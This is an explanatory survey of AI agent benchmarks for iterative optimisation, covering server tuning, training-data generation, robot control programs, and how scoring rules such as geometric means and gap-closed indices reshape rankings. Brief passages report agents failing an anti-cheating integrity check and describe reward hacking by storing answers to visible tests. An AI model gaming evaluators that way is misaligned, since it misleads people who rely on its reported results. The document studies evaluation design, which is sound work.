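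Redko and colleagues found that a feedback loop improved a larger share of GPU kernels than sampling did in nearly every setting, compared with each kernel's first version. GPU kernels are the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics chips. In the loop, one agent diagnosed errors or suggested optimisations and another rewrote the code, for up to five rounds. The sampling agent wrote five candidates independently, then a sixth after reading feedback on all of them. However, the loop had more chances to show an improvement, because its figure counts improvements from any of four revisions, while the sampling agent's counts only the sixth candidate.

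With feedback, the share of correct kernels generally rose from the first round to the fifth in CUDA, the usual language for Nvidia's chips, but fell in the internal language of the TVM compiler, which is rarer in public code. For GPT-OSS-120B on the harder set of small kernels, the share rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA and fell from 65% to 35% in TVM's language. Redko and colleagues suggest that a model needs to know a language well before it can act on feedback about its code, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

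Kaggle competitions come close to the case Voboril and Szeider described, in which valid candidates are rare. When Gideoni and colleagues ran their simple methods on ten competitions from MLE-bench, programs written in one go almost never ran without errors, because they depended on details of the data that the descriptions didn't mention. Resampling without any feedback was therefore hardly usable, and the researchers had to let both methods read the error messages and debug each program until it worked.

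Once the programs ran, the advantage of seeing earlier ones was less certain. The sequential method beat independent sampling in seven of the ten competitions, but chance alone would produce at least that many wins 17% of the time. It reached at least the silver-medal level in five competitions, compared with three for independent sampling and three for AIDE, which also keeps its history.

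## What agents do over the course of a run

Two agents can finish with the same score after very different runs. Suppose each has two hours to speed up a program, and each submits a version three times as fast as the original. One agent reached that speed in twenty minutes and changed nothing afterwards. The other tried ten designs, reached six times the original speed, and then broke its best version while trying to improve it. The first agent needs to search more widely and the second to keep its good versions.

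A record of the run shows when the agent first produced a working version, how many different ideas it tried, whether its later attempts were better than its earlier ones, and whether it submitted its best attempt.

### InferenceBench: two hours to speed up a model

*InferenceBench* (2026) gives an agent a small language model (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3), one H100 and two hours. The agent has to set up a server, a program that receives requests and returns the model's answers, and make it as fast as possible. It gets no starting code. It can install an existing serving program, such as the open-source vLLM, or write its own. Each run has one of four goals:

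| Scenario | Workload | What the agent should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | prompts of up to 8,192 tokens, one at a time | time until the first token of the answer |
| Long answers | answers of up to 8,192 tokens, one at a time | time per token after the first |
| Heavy traffic | up to 64 requests at once | requests completed per second |
| Mixed | medium-length requests, four at a time | a combination of all three |

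The agent can run an evaluation script at any time to measure speed and accuracy. If it stops early, the harness restarts it until the two hours are up. The final evaluation uses different requests and tests only the server that the agent leaves running. This server must keep at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions and pass an integrity check for cheating. The score is the speedup over a simple server built with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A run that fails either check or leaves no working server scores 1×, the same as no improvement.

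*InferenceBench* tested 15 agent configurations, each a model in a particular harness, with three runs per scenario. Of the 180 runs, 117 (65%) passed both gates. In 34 runs the server failed or didn't complete the accuracy test, in 18 it didn't work at the final evaluation, and in 11 it failed the integrity gate.

The benchmark also includes automated searches over vLLM's settings, which had the same two hours but no language model choosing the settings. Random search picks settings without using earlier results, while SMAC uses those results to pick promising ones. The table gives average speedups for some of the methods. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scenarios.

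| Method | Overall | Long prompts | Long answers | Heavy traffic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC search | 11.53× | 4.37× | 15.23× | 46.70× | 5.69× |
| Random search | 10.20× | 4.21× | 11.34× | 41.81× | 5.42× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08× | 3.47× | 12.03× | 33.93× | 3.01× |
| GLM-5 | 6.20× | 3.44× | 4.45× | 26.36× | 3.66× |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22× | 3.06× | 2.59× | 19.11× | 2.08× |
| vLLM with default settings | 4.05× | 1.25× | 2.25× | 48.69× | 1.96× |
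| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25× | 1.07× | 1.00× | 19.02× | 1.27× |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, but its lead over GLM-5 is about as large as the uncertainty in the difference. Eight of the 15 agents scored below 4.05×, so they would have done better by just running vLLM with its default settings.

In heavy traffic, every agent's average score was below that of vLLM's default settings. *InferenceBench* attributes this to shallow search, but both automated searches over vLLM's settings also scored slightly below the defaults. Switching to another serving program, Hugging Face's TGI, brought a bigger improvement, and random search reached 89.00× with it.

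The automated searches had one advantage over the agents, which was that researchers had already chosen the settings to vary and written the code to start the server. To test how much this mattered, *InferenceBench* gave two agents a working vLLM server at the start. GPT-5.4 then passed both gates in all 12 runs, up from 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 11, up from 5. Their overall speedups work out at about 6.2× and 7.8×, up from 5.08× and 2.25×. Setting up a server was a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.7, but both agents still trailed random search. An agent with full control of the machine could have written its own random search.

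### Many ideas but few experiments

The agents knew which techniques might help but rarely experimented with them. They mentioned quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and time, in 96% of runs, and speculation, in which the server predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them, in 84%. The final server used vLLM in 169 of the 180 runs. The median run tried one combination of non-default vLLM settings in two hours, and only 8% of runs tried more than one. Of the 117 runs that passed both gates, at least 105 tried no more than one.

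Agents often restarted the server, but 81% of restarts kept the same settings. The agents were recovering from crashes rather than comparing alternatives. In one run on the long-answer scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 had a working server after 28 minutes. It tried two small changes, ran out of memory, and decided that further changes might break the server. It spent roughly the last 90 minutes checking that the server was still ready.

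Sticking with vLLM limited GPT-5.4's speedup in heavy traffic, which rose from 25.84× to 61.38× when *InferenceBench* required the agent to use TGI. The agent could tune TGI reasonably well but hadn't chosen it by itself. Random search reached 89.00×, which suggests that the agent also tested too few settings.

*ISO-Bench* similarly found that agents often identified the right bottleneck but failed to produce a working solution. Its 54 tasks come from real improvements to vLLM and SGLang, another serving program.

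Some runs were more methodical. On the mixed scenario, GPT-5.4 started with a speedup of only 1.1×. It listed three possible changes and tested them one at a time, which let it see which ones helped. It first raised the number of requests the server handles together, then added caching for repeated beginnings of prompts, and both changes helped. The third change, a different number format for the model's working memory, slowed down token generation, so the agent reversed it and kept the other two.

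### Good servers lost before the end

An agent can also get a poor final score because it found a good server and then lost it. *InferenceBench* therefore scored each run a second time, using the best valid server the agent had measured during the run. The table shows both scores, and the last column gives the final score divided by the best-server score.

| Agent | Final server | Best server seen | Share kept |
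|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08× | 9.44× | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.16× | 8.12× | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.89× | 7.77× | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22× | 6.81× | 62% |
| GLM-5 | 6.20× | 6.36× | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25× | 2.65× | 85% |

Claude Opus 4.6 rises from eighth place to third when agents are ranked by their best servers instead of their final ones, while GLM-5 drops from second to fifth. GLM-5 ranked second on final servers because it kept nearly all the gains it found. It usually ran vLLM with a few simple settings, whereas agents that tried more ambitious setups were more likely to end with incompatible software or a server that failed the accuracy test.

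In one failed run on the mixed scenario, Opus 4.6 started with quantization, restarted the server with the same settings, and then changed how vLLM runs the model. Next it removed quantization and changed the memory format at the same time, without measuring the effect of either. The server crashed, and the run had no usable result. Among the 63 failed runs, *InferenceBench* found none in which the agent clearly returned to an earlier, simpler setup after a failed experiment.

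The paper concludes that agents are able to match automated search and lack only reliability and discipline. Its main evidence is a combined score of 12.34×, which takes the best-seen result from whichever agent did best in each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest best-seen score of any single agent, 9.44×, which is below random search at 10.20×. Keeping its best servers would have closed about 40% of Sonnet's gap to SMAC, and closing the rest would have required finding better ones. The best-seen scores are probably slightly too high, because each is the highest of several noisy measurements.

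### Clearer instructions and longer runs

The way Claude Opus 4.7 worked contributed a lot to its low rank. In another experiment, the prompt told agents to measure a baseline first, change one thing per experiment, log every result, and reserve the last 15 minutes for checking the server. It didn't suggest any software or settings. With this prompt, Opus 4.7 passed both gates in 11 of 12 runs instead of 5, and its speedup rose from 2.25× to 8.61×, higher than any agent achieved with the standard prompt. GPT-5.4, which was already more reliable, improved only from 5.08× to 5.51×. The experiment changed several instructions at once, so it doesn't show which ones helped Opus 4.7.

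Extra time was less useful. *InferenceBench* gave three older Claude models between one and eight hours:

| Agent | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.42× | 3.37× | 3.31× | 3.24× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92× | 2.96× | 2.92× | 2.81× |

Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly, from 1.05× in one hour to 1.35× in eight. The declines after two hours are far smaller than the margins of error, so they aren't evidence that extra time did harm. Extra time could still lower a score, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to break a working server. If the agent's best server counted, continuing could not lower its score.

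These results date from April 2026, and newer models have made use of much longer runs on another task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a set quality as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tracks each agent's best record over a run that can last days, and lower numbers are better. Claude Fable 5 had a record of 3,010 after 24 hours and eventually reached 2,726, which closed 81.7% of the gap. It had closed about 41% after 24 hours, so half of its progress came after the first day. Claude Opus 5 went from 3,045 to 2,920, closing 53.6% of the gap. GPT-5.5 closed only 8.1% and set no new record after the first 24 hours.

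EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (December 2026) describes a test that gave agents up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 tasks. This count doesn't show when the improvements happened during the runs.

### Whether later attempts are better

*RSIBench-Data* follows newer agents round by round. Each agent must improve another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, by producing training data for it. In each round, the agent submits a set of examples and a few training settings. A shared service uses them to train a fresh copy of the base model, then returns the copy's score and records of how it handled the test tasks. The agent has 16 hours and $500 for training, and at the end it chooses one of the trained models for the official evaluation.

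Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra ran in Codex. Each agent worked once on each of six target benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPQA Diamond (science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics).

In 20 of these 24 runs, the chosen model beat the unmodified base model. The largest gain was on SWE-bench Verified, from 12% to 46% with data from Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, the two Claude agents lowered the model's score from 61% to 56% and 52%.

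In 14 of the 24 runs (58%), a later attempt beat the first valid one. *RSIBench-Data* treats this as a sign that the agents learned from feedback, but repeated guessing would have the same effect. Among n independent attempts, at least one later attempt beats the first with probability 1 − 1/n. The runs had between 2 and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5. At these lengths, guessing would beat the first attempt in about 16 to 20 of the 24 runs, or somewhat fewer with ties, so the 14 improvements alone are not evidence of learning.

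Only one of the benchmark's runs first reached its best score on its last attempt. In the other 23, the agent continued after reaching its best score; 18 ended with a worse attempt and five with an attempt that equalled the best. These final scores are less informative, because no run can end above its own best score.

Taken together, the runs show no sign of steady improvement. The first attempt was the best or tied for best in ten runs, and the last attempt in six. If the attempts were in random order, the two would be equally likely to be the best. This doesn't prove that the agents got worse, since an agent that gives up after a disappointing attempt will rarely finish on its best one.

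In some runs, the agent appears to learn. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5's first eight valid attempts all scored 15% or lower. The ninth reached 55% and the tenth 55.83%, and all the later ones stayed between 47.5% and 55.83%. One lucky guess would not explain why the scores stayed high. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3%, 4%, 6%, 6%, 8%, 7% and 9%. Each percentage point is one task out of 100, so single steps mean little, but the overall rise is more convincing.

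### Habits of the stronger runs

*RSIBench-Data* compares the records of strong and weak runs and identifies four habits in the stronger ones. Agents in those runs correctly identified what the target model was bad at, checked their data against something other than a model's opinion, matched the examples to the behaviour under test, and kept their best models. The comparison can't prove that these habits caused the gains, because the paper identified them after the results were known and other things also changed between attempts.

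Claude Sonnet 5's mathematics run shows why a good diagnosis matters. Its score barely changed over eight rounds of revision, then jumped after a larger change of strategy. To check their data, agents on AIME filtered problems by whether separate answers agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro used recorded coding sessions in which the repair had worked.

GPT-5.6 Sol found that its training examples had to teach the target model to review, test and submit its changes, as well as to make correct repairs. The score fell from 8% to 7% when the agent added artificial examples of finishing a task, and rose to 9% when it used real submissions from successful sessions. On SWE-bench Verified, training on final actions alone gave a score of 39%, compared with 8% for training on every turn, though other training choices also differed.

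Agents were much better at keeping their best work here than on *InferenceBench*. In all 12 runs on GPQA Diamond, AIME and Terminal-Bench, the agent submitted the model with the best score it had seen. One likely reason is that every trained model remains available as a separate checkpoint, so a bad later attempt can't damage a good earlier one. On Terminal-Bench, though, each agent still spent another $24 to $97 after first reaching its best score, without improving on it.

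Agents may do better with fewer attempts if they reason more about each one. *RSIBench-Data* ran Claude Sonnet 5 on SWE-bench Verified at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, the agent made one fewer valid attempt but trained its chosen model on 149 records instead of 50. Its first attempt scored 36%, compared with 25% at the lower level, and its official score was 52%, compared with 35%. However, each level was run only once, and training cost more than twice as much at the higher level.

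Progress within a run doesn't always lead to a useful result. In a separate experiment, Kimi K2.6 wrote data to train its own model for SWE-Bench Pro. After an abandoned first attempt, its scores were 8%, 10%, 21%, 16%, 22% and 21%. A best-so-far curve would show a large improvement, but every version scored below the original model's 33%. The 22% came from an attempt that deliberately used only one training step on a single short example. That should barely change the model, so part of the gap to 33% may come from noise or from a difference in how the original and trained models were run.

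### New structures and better numbers

*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents made progress by redesigning their programs or by adjusting the numbers in them. The programs controlled simulated robots and vehicles or navigated mazes. In each of 16 environments, an agent could test its programs for 128 episodes, such as laps of a track or attempts at a maze. It decided when to test and how many episodes to use each time, and after each test it could read the rewards and a detailed record of what had happened.

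GPT-5.5 came first in nine environments and first or second in all 16. Claude Opus 4.7 won five, and MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro won one each. The agents differed most on tasks where a program needed new parts, such as a way to recognise the road in an image or to remember a maze. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best agent's result, Opus 4.7 averaged 1.00 on these tasks, GPT-5.5 0.98, MiniMax-M3 0.19 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.03. On tasks where a simple controller mostly needs the right settings, all four scored between 0.67 and 0.99.

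The next table shows how often an edit led to a new best score on hidden validation cases. A structural edit changes the form of the program, while a parameter edit keeps the form and mainly adjusts numbers.

| Agent | Structural edits, tasks that need new parts | Structural edits, tuning tasks | Parameter edits, tuning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41% of 37 | 38% of 48 | 61% of 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% of 31 | 26% of 123 | 21% of 58 |
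| MiniMax-M3 | 10% of 39 | 25% of 100 | 25% of 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% of 132 | 30% of 112 | 38% of 21 |

New bests become rarer as attempts accumulate, so an agent that tests more versions will tend to have a lower percentage that set a new best. The totals still differ clearly in the first column, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each set about 15 new bests and the other two set about four each. DeepSeek V4 Pro made more structural changes than any other agent on these tasks, but few of them helped, so trying many different ideas is not by itself a sign of good search.

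Even a tuning task may require the right program structure first. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to walk across uneven ground. Only GPT-5.5 found a workable gait, and it scored 248.9 in the final test. The other agents all finished below zero, because adjusting the numbers in a program without a workable gait didn't make the robot walk.

The records also show agents using feedback sensibly. In CarRacing, GPT-5.5 removed a small steering correction, saw this help in one case but hurt in most others, and put it back. Claude Opus 4.7 removed active braking, found that the car failed again in situations it had previously handled, and restored its earlier method. Both scored just over 600, while MiniMax-M3 scored 233 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 25. As in *RSIBench-Data*, each agent had only one run per task.

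### Scoring the last solution or the best one

Benchmarks differ in which of an agent's solutions they score and in who chooses it:

| Benchmark | Solution that counts | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceBench | the server running at the end | the agent |
| Accelerate Bench | the final submission | the agent |
| RSIBench-Data | one of the trained models | the agent, using scores from the run |
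| Frontier-Eng | the best feasible attempt | the evaluator, using scores the agent has seen |
| EvoPolicyGym | the version with the best validation score | the evaluator, using scores the agent hasn't seen |

Scoring the final submission measures what a user would receive. Someone who asks an agent for a fast server can't use one that worked an hour ago but has since crashed. This method also tests judgement, because the agent has to decide when a risky change is worth trying and when to return to an earlier version. But one mistake in the last few minutes can erase two hours of good work, and the score is then a poor measure of the agent's ability to find improvements. Scoring only the final submission also makes results less stable. On the long-prompt and mixed scenarios of *InferenceBench*, the median agent moved by about two quartiles of the ranking across its three runs.

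Scoring the best attempt measures search more clearly. An agent can take risks, since a failed experiment uses up only time or money. But an agent that makes many careless attempts can benefit from luck, and its score doesn't show whether it would have recognised its best solution. Extra attempts help more when the evaluator picks the best attempt using the same measurements that decide the final score.

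Wang, Song and colleagues avoid that last problem by using three sets of cases. The agent sees results from the training cases, the evaluator picks a version using 16 validation cases, and the published score comes from 32 others. Because the evaluator picks the version, the benchmark can't show whether the agent would have chosen well. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the top two places there but came seventh and thirteenth on *InferenceBench*, although the tasks and the competing agents also differed.

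A harness could make the choice of method matter less by saving each version that passes the checks and restoring the fastest one at the end, as AIDE's tree of solutions allows on Kaggle tasks. Saving a server's launch script may not be enough, since an agent can also break the software the script depends on. The harness would need to save the whole environment and leave enough time to test the restored server.

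## Turning many scores into one number

OPT-BENCH scores its tasks in prediction errors, accuracies, route lengths and numbers of colours, so a direct average of the scores would be meaningless. A benchmark has to convert such results to a common scale before it can publish one figure per agent. The choice of scale and type of average can determine which agent ranks first.

### Average ratios

One common scale is the ratio of the new score to the old one. If an agent makes one program twice as fast and another half as fast, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25. This looks like a 25% improvement. But dividing the original speeds by the agent's gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each set of programs would be 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. For n ratios it is

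(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

and here it equals √(2 × 0.5) = 1, or no change overall.

The ratio of new score to old falls below 1 when an agent improves on a task where lower scores are better. Suppose an agent raises the accuracy on one task from 0.40 to 0.80 and cuts the error on another from 0.30 to 0.15. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, although both results improved. Dividing the old error by the new one gives 2 for the second task as well, so the average becomes 2.

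OPT-BENCH's improvement rate is an average of ratios. In defining it, Li and colleagues don't mention inverting the ratios for the 12 of 20 Kaggle metrics that measure error, but their results suggest that they did. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o's ratios to the starting scripts averaged 1.26 after 20 steps. Without inversion, lower errors would give 12 ratios below 1, so the other eight would have to average more than (20 × 1.26 − 12) / 8 = 1.65. Those eight metrics, such as accuracy, can't exceed 1, so the starting scripts would have had to score around 0.6 or lower on them, even if GPT-4o's solutions were perfect.

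Even with inversion, one task can dominate the average. For example, nineteen ratios of 1.05 and one of 23 average 2.15, the same as GPT-4.1's rate over the memoryless baseline, but their geometric mean is 1.23. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that averaging across such different competitions may cause scale inconsistencies.

*EPOCH* (2026) uses differences rather than ratios to compare its full search system with versions that lack one part. It sets the sign of each difference so that positive means better, and applies a sign test to the number of tasks won. No task can dominate this count, but a tiny improvement counts as much as a huge one.

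### The gap depends on the reference

The gap closed is the agent's change in score divided by the difference between the reference score and the starting score. Error measures need no inversion, because both differences are negative and the signs cancel. The result depends heavily on the reference, however. An agent that raises accuracy from 0.78 to 0.80 closes 0.02 / 0.04 = 50% of the gap to an expert at 0.82, but 0.02 / 0.22 = 9% of the gap to a perfect score, which means it eliminated 9% of the errors.

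GPT-4o closed 61% of the gap on OPT-BENCH's Kaggle tasks, while the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% on RSI Bench. The benchmarks use different tasks, and OPT-BENCH measures the gap to expert solutions while RSI Bench measures it to theoretical limits.

*RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing recursive self-improvement, also measures how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score is closed. Its index averages this fraction over five benchmarks. Small losses count heavily when the starting score is high, because the gap is small. For example, with only two benchmarks, suppose one score falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and the other rises from 0.20 to 0.60. The average score rises from 0.575 to 0.75, but the fractions are −1 and 0.5, so the index is −0.25.

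The best result from any agent can also serve as the reference. Liu and colleagues tried this on results from the first version of Accelerate Bench, where the best speedups ranged from 1.002× to 89×. GPT-6 Astra's score was 40.3% relative to the starting programs and 71.3% relative to the best results. In one atmosphere simulation, the best agent saved about 2.1% of the runtime, so an agent that saved 1% would close nearly half the gap to the best result. Timing noise alone could produce a 1% saving.

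### Speedups and saved runtime

Suppose two programs each took 60 seconds, and an agent's versions take 30 and 120 seconds. Four rules give four different results:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average speedup | (2 + 0.5) / 2 | 1.25× |
| Geometric mean | √(2 × 0.5) | 1× |
| Harmonic mean | 2 / (1/2 + 1/0.5) | 0.8× |
| Average runtime saved, slowdowns counted as 0 | (50% + 0%) / 2 | 25% |

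AlgoTune uses the harmonic mean, which divides the number of programs by the sum of their inverse speedups. When the original programs all took the same time, the harmonic mean equals the speedup of the whole set. Here the total time rose from 120 to 150 seconds, so the speedup is 120 / 150 = 0.8.

Accelerate Bench averages the share of runtime saved, which is 1 − 1/s for a speedup of s. If failures and slowdowns count as a speedup of 1×, an average saving of r means that the harmonic mean of the speedups is 1 / (1 − r), so average saving and harmonic mean speedup rank agents in the same order.

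SWE-fficiency divides an agent's speedup on each task by the expert's, then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which very low values dominate. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 488 of the 498 tasks but reaches only 1% of the expert's speedup on the other ten. Its score is 498 / (488 + 1,000) = 0.33, and those ten tasks contribute two-thirds of the denominator. Chen, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in real results, where the worst ten tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight (*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, 2026). Eight submissions appeared on both the SWE-fficiency and GSO leaderboards, and the two rankings ordered 9 of the 28 pairs differently, though the benchmarks also use different tasks.

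### Two Claude agents in two orders

On Accelerate Bench, the choice between two reasonable rules changes the winner:

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average runtime saved | 67.4% | 59.4% |
| Equivalent harmonic mean | 3.07× | 2.46× |
| Geometric mean speedup | 3.83× | 3.94× |
| Programs at least 5× faster | 11 | 11 |

Saved runtime favors agents that speed up every program at least moderately, while the geometric mean gives more credit for very large speedups. An agent that makes two programs 3× faster saves 67% of the runtime and has a geometric mean of 3×. An agent that makes one program 16× faster and leaves the other unchanged saves 47% of the runtime but has a geometric mean of 4×.

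Three of Opus's runs count as failures because Anthropic's safety system stopped them. Claude Code normally passes blocked requests to an older Claude model, but the researchers' setup sent every request to the model under test. According to Liu and colleagues, Opus would have scored 65.2% if it had matched Sonnet's results on those three tasks. This implies that Sonnet averaged about 68% on the other 29 tasks, against 65.6% for Opus. Most of Sonnet's 8-point lead therefore comes from counting the three stopped runs as failures.

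Other testers treat refusals differently. If a model refuses and a fallback model completes the attempt, Artificial Analysis scores it like any other attempt. Vals AI has published results both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. Publishing both is more informative, because a user may care about the complete service or only about the model.

### Medals and ranks

MLE-bench avoids combining scores in different units by awarding medals based on how each result compares with a human leaderboard. An agent that earns medals in 30 of the benchmark's 75 competitions scores 40%, whether the medals are gold or bronze.

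Average ranks don't need a human leaderboard, but they depend on which other agents take part. In this example, lower ranks are better and no agent's results change:

| Agents compared | A's ranks on three tasks | A's average | B's ranks on three tasks | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| A, B, C and D | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |

C and D do worse than A and B on the first two tasks, but they come between B and A on the third. Adding them puts B ahead of A. *Frontier-Eng*'s main ranking uses average ranks, so adding a new model could change the order of the existing ones in the same way.

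*Frontier-Eng* results can also be reported in medal points. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *RRSI* that a harness they had improved on other engineering tasks gained 4.3 medal points on *Frontier-Eng*, or 24.3%, which implies a rise from about 17.7 to 22.0 points. The percentage sounds much larger than the point gain because the starting score was low.

### Failures and weak starting solutions

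A benchmark also needs a score for an agent that submits nothing usable. A single speedup of zero would make a geometric mean zero, so Accelerate Bench counts a failed program as 1× when calculating that mean. A failed program therefore counts the same as one the agent left unchanged, although a user would much prefer the unchanged program.

| Benchmark | Invalid or missing result | Valid result worse than the start |
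|---|---|---|
| Accelerate Bench, runtime saved | 0 | 0 |
| RSI Bench | 0 | negative, down to −100 |
| RSIGym | 0, before calculating the gap | negative |

RSIGym penalises an agent for breaking a working system, but RSI Bench doesn't, because zero means different things on the two benchmarks. On RSI Bench, zero is the level of the starting solution. In RSIGym, it is the lowest possible raw score, so a system that started at 0.5 and returned no results would have a gap closed of (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1.

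A weak starting solution makes any later improvement look larger. In the next example, the agent's final program always takes 10 seconds and the reference program takes 8:

| Starting runtime | Speedup | Runtime saved | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 10× | 90% | 98% |
| 20 seconds | 2× | 50% | 83% |

In one such task from Accelerate Bench, the agent has to solve a large system of equations. The system's special structure allows a direct solution, but the starting program doesn't use one. Liu and colleagues wrote a direct solver that was 21× to 22× faster than the starting program, while a program by DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 26× faster. Comparing the agent's program with this reference solution shows that most of its speedup was available to anyone who noticed the structure, which the 26× figure alone doesn't show.

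### How many runs it takes to separate two agents

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which reruns many benchmarks in a common framework, found that 13 of GSO's 102 human reference solutions failed because of variations in timing. An agent that submitted those same 102 solutions would have scored 87%.

Scores also vary because agents make different choices in each run. On Accelerate Bench, differences from timing and checking the same programs again accounted for only about a third of the variance between GPT-6 Astra's runs, although three runs are too few for a precise estimate.

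If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference between two agents, then each agent needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ / d)²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The table uses the standard deviations of GPT-6 Astra (2.5 points) and Hy4-Preview (4.4).

| True difference | Runs per agent, σ = 2.5 | Runs per agent, σ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 25 | 78 |
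| 4 points | 7 | 20 |
| 8 points | 2 | 5 |

The formula is somewhat optimistic for very few runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 2 points apart, so separating them would take about 25 runs each. With 32 tasks of up to eight hours, that could take 6,400 hours per agent.

Repeated runs also can't show whether the ranking would hold on other tasks. Liu and colleagues estimated this by drawing new sets of 32 tasks from the existing ones, with repeats allowed. Only 64 of the 120 pairs of agents differed clearly. Sonnet's lead over Opus had a 95% interval of 0.0 to 17.3 points, and narrowing it would require more tasks.

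An agent needs a similar check when it decides which of its changes to keep. Before the search began, Xia and colleagues ran their unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varied by chance. If later gains were no larger than that variation, they treated the search as stalled and reserved some edits for untried parts of the harness.

### Scoring improvement over time

None of these rules accounts for how quickly an agent improved. On OPT-BENCH's Kaggle tasks, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B both closed 0.58 of the gap in 20 steps, but after five steps GPT-4.1 had closed 0.40 and Qwen3-32B only 0.18. Measuring speed of improvement requires a result after every attempt, a common scale for all tasks, and a budget in the same unit for every agent. If the final grade uses hidden data, the evaluator also has to grade the intermediate versions on that data, without showing the agent the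 results.

The area under the best-so-far curve is one such score. If qₜ is the best result up to attempt t, on a scale from 0 to 1, then over B attempts the area is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_B) / B

Suppose two agents start at 0 and have ten attempts each. One reaches 0.8 on its second attempt and the other on its ninth, and neither improves further. Their final scores are equal, but their areas are 9 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.72 and 2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.16. Joining the published points for the two OPT-BENCH models with straight lines gives areas of about 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and 0.37 for Qwen3-32B.

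SWE-bench, AlgoTune, MLE-bench, OPT-BENCH and RSI Bench don't use such an area as their main score, but some newer work does. *FGSS-BO* (2026), which tests a search method that uses a language model, reports the area beside the final best result. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, combine the two in a benchmark that includes database tuning, chip design and molecular design:

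score = 0.7 × area + 0.3 × final best result

The two agents in the example would score 0.74 and 0.35. Only evaluations of solutions count toward the budget, so an agent can reason and run other code for as long as it likes without lowering its score. Agents that progress in different ways can also get the same score. An agent that reaches 0.6 at once and stays there scores 0.60, and so does one that averages 0.43 along the way but finishes at a perfect 1.

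Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* describes a benchmark of machine-learning research that rewards fast, sustained progress. Different models did better over different lengths of time, so the choice of time budget can also affect the ranking. *LLM-First Search* (2025) reports an "area under the performance profile", which measures how often a method comes close to the best method on each task and doesn't involve time.

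Repeated guessing also raises a best-so-far curve, so a large area isn't enough to show that an agent learned from feedback. In *AgentHPOBench* (2026), where agents tune the settings of machine-learning models, GPT-5.5 was not clearly ahead of random search when the best attempt counted. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) builds this comparison into its score:

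(agent's area − random search's area) / (best statistical method's area − random search's area)

Random search scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1. If their areas were 0.50 and 0.70, an agent with an area of 0.60 would score 0.5, and one with an area of 0.45 would score −0.25.

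## Keeping agents from gaming or overfitting the feedback

Detailed, frequent feedback helps an agent improve its solution, but it also makes it easier for the agent to fit the evaluator instead of the task. A single pass-or-fail result reveals little about the test cases, but an agent that can check its exact score hundreds of times may end up with a solution that works only on those cases. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that any action that can raise the score is in effect part of the task, whatever the designers intended.

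An agent can overfit to the evaluator without cheating, by trying many solutions and keeping one that scores well on the validation data by chance. It can also hack the reward, for example by submitting a program that stores the answers to the visible tests. Either way, the score falls on new data.

### Lucky winners

Suppose an agent trains 50 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80%. It tests them on 1,600 validation examples, which gives each score a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600), or one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will average about 82.2%. The agent keeps that classifier and reports a gain of 2.2 points, but the classifier is still 80% accurate on new data. Retesting on the same 1,600 examples would give the same inflated score, so the agent can detect the error only with new data.

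For k equally good candidates and a standard error of σ, the winner's score is too high by σ × mₖ on average, where mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Candidates tested | Average excess with an error of one point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
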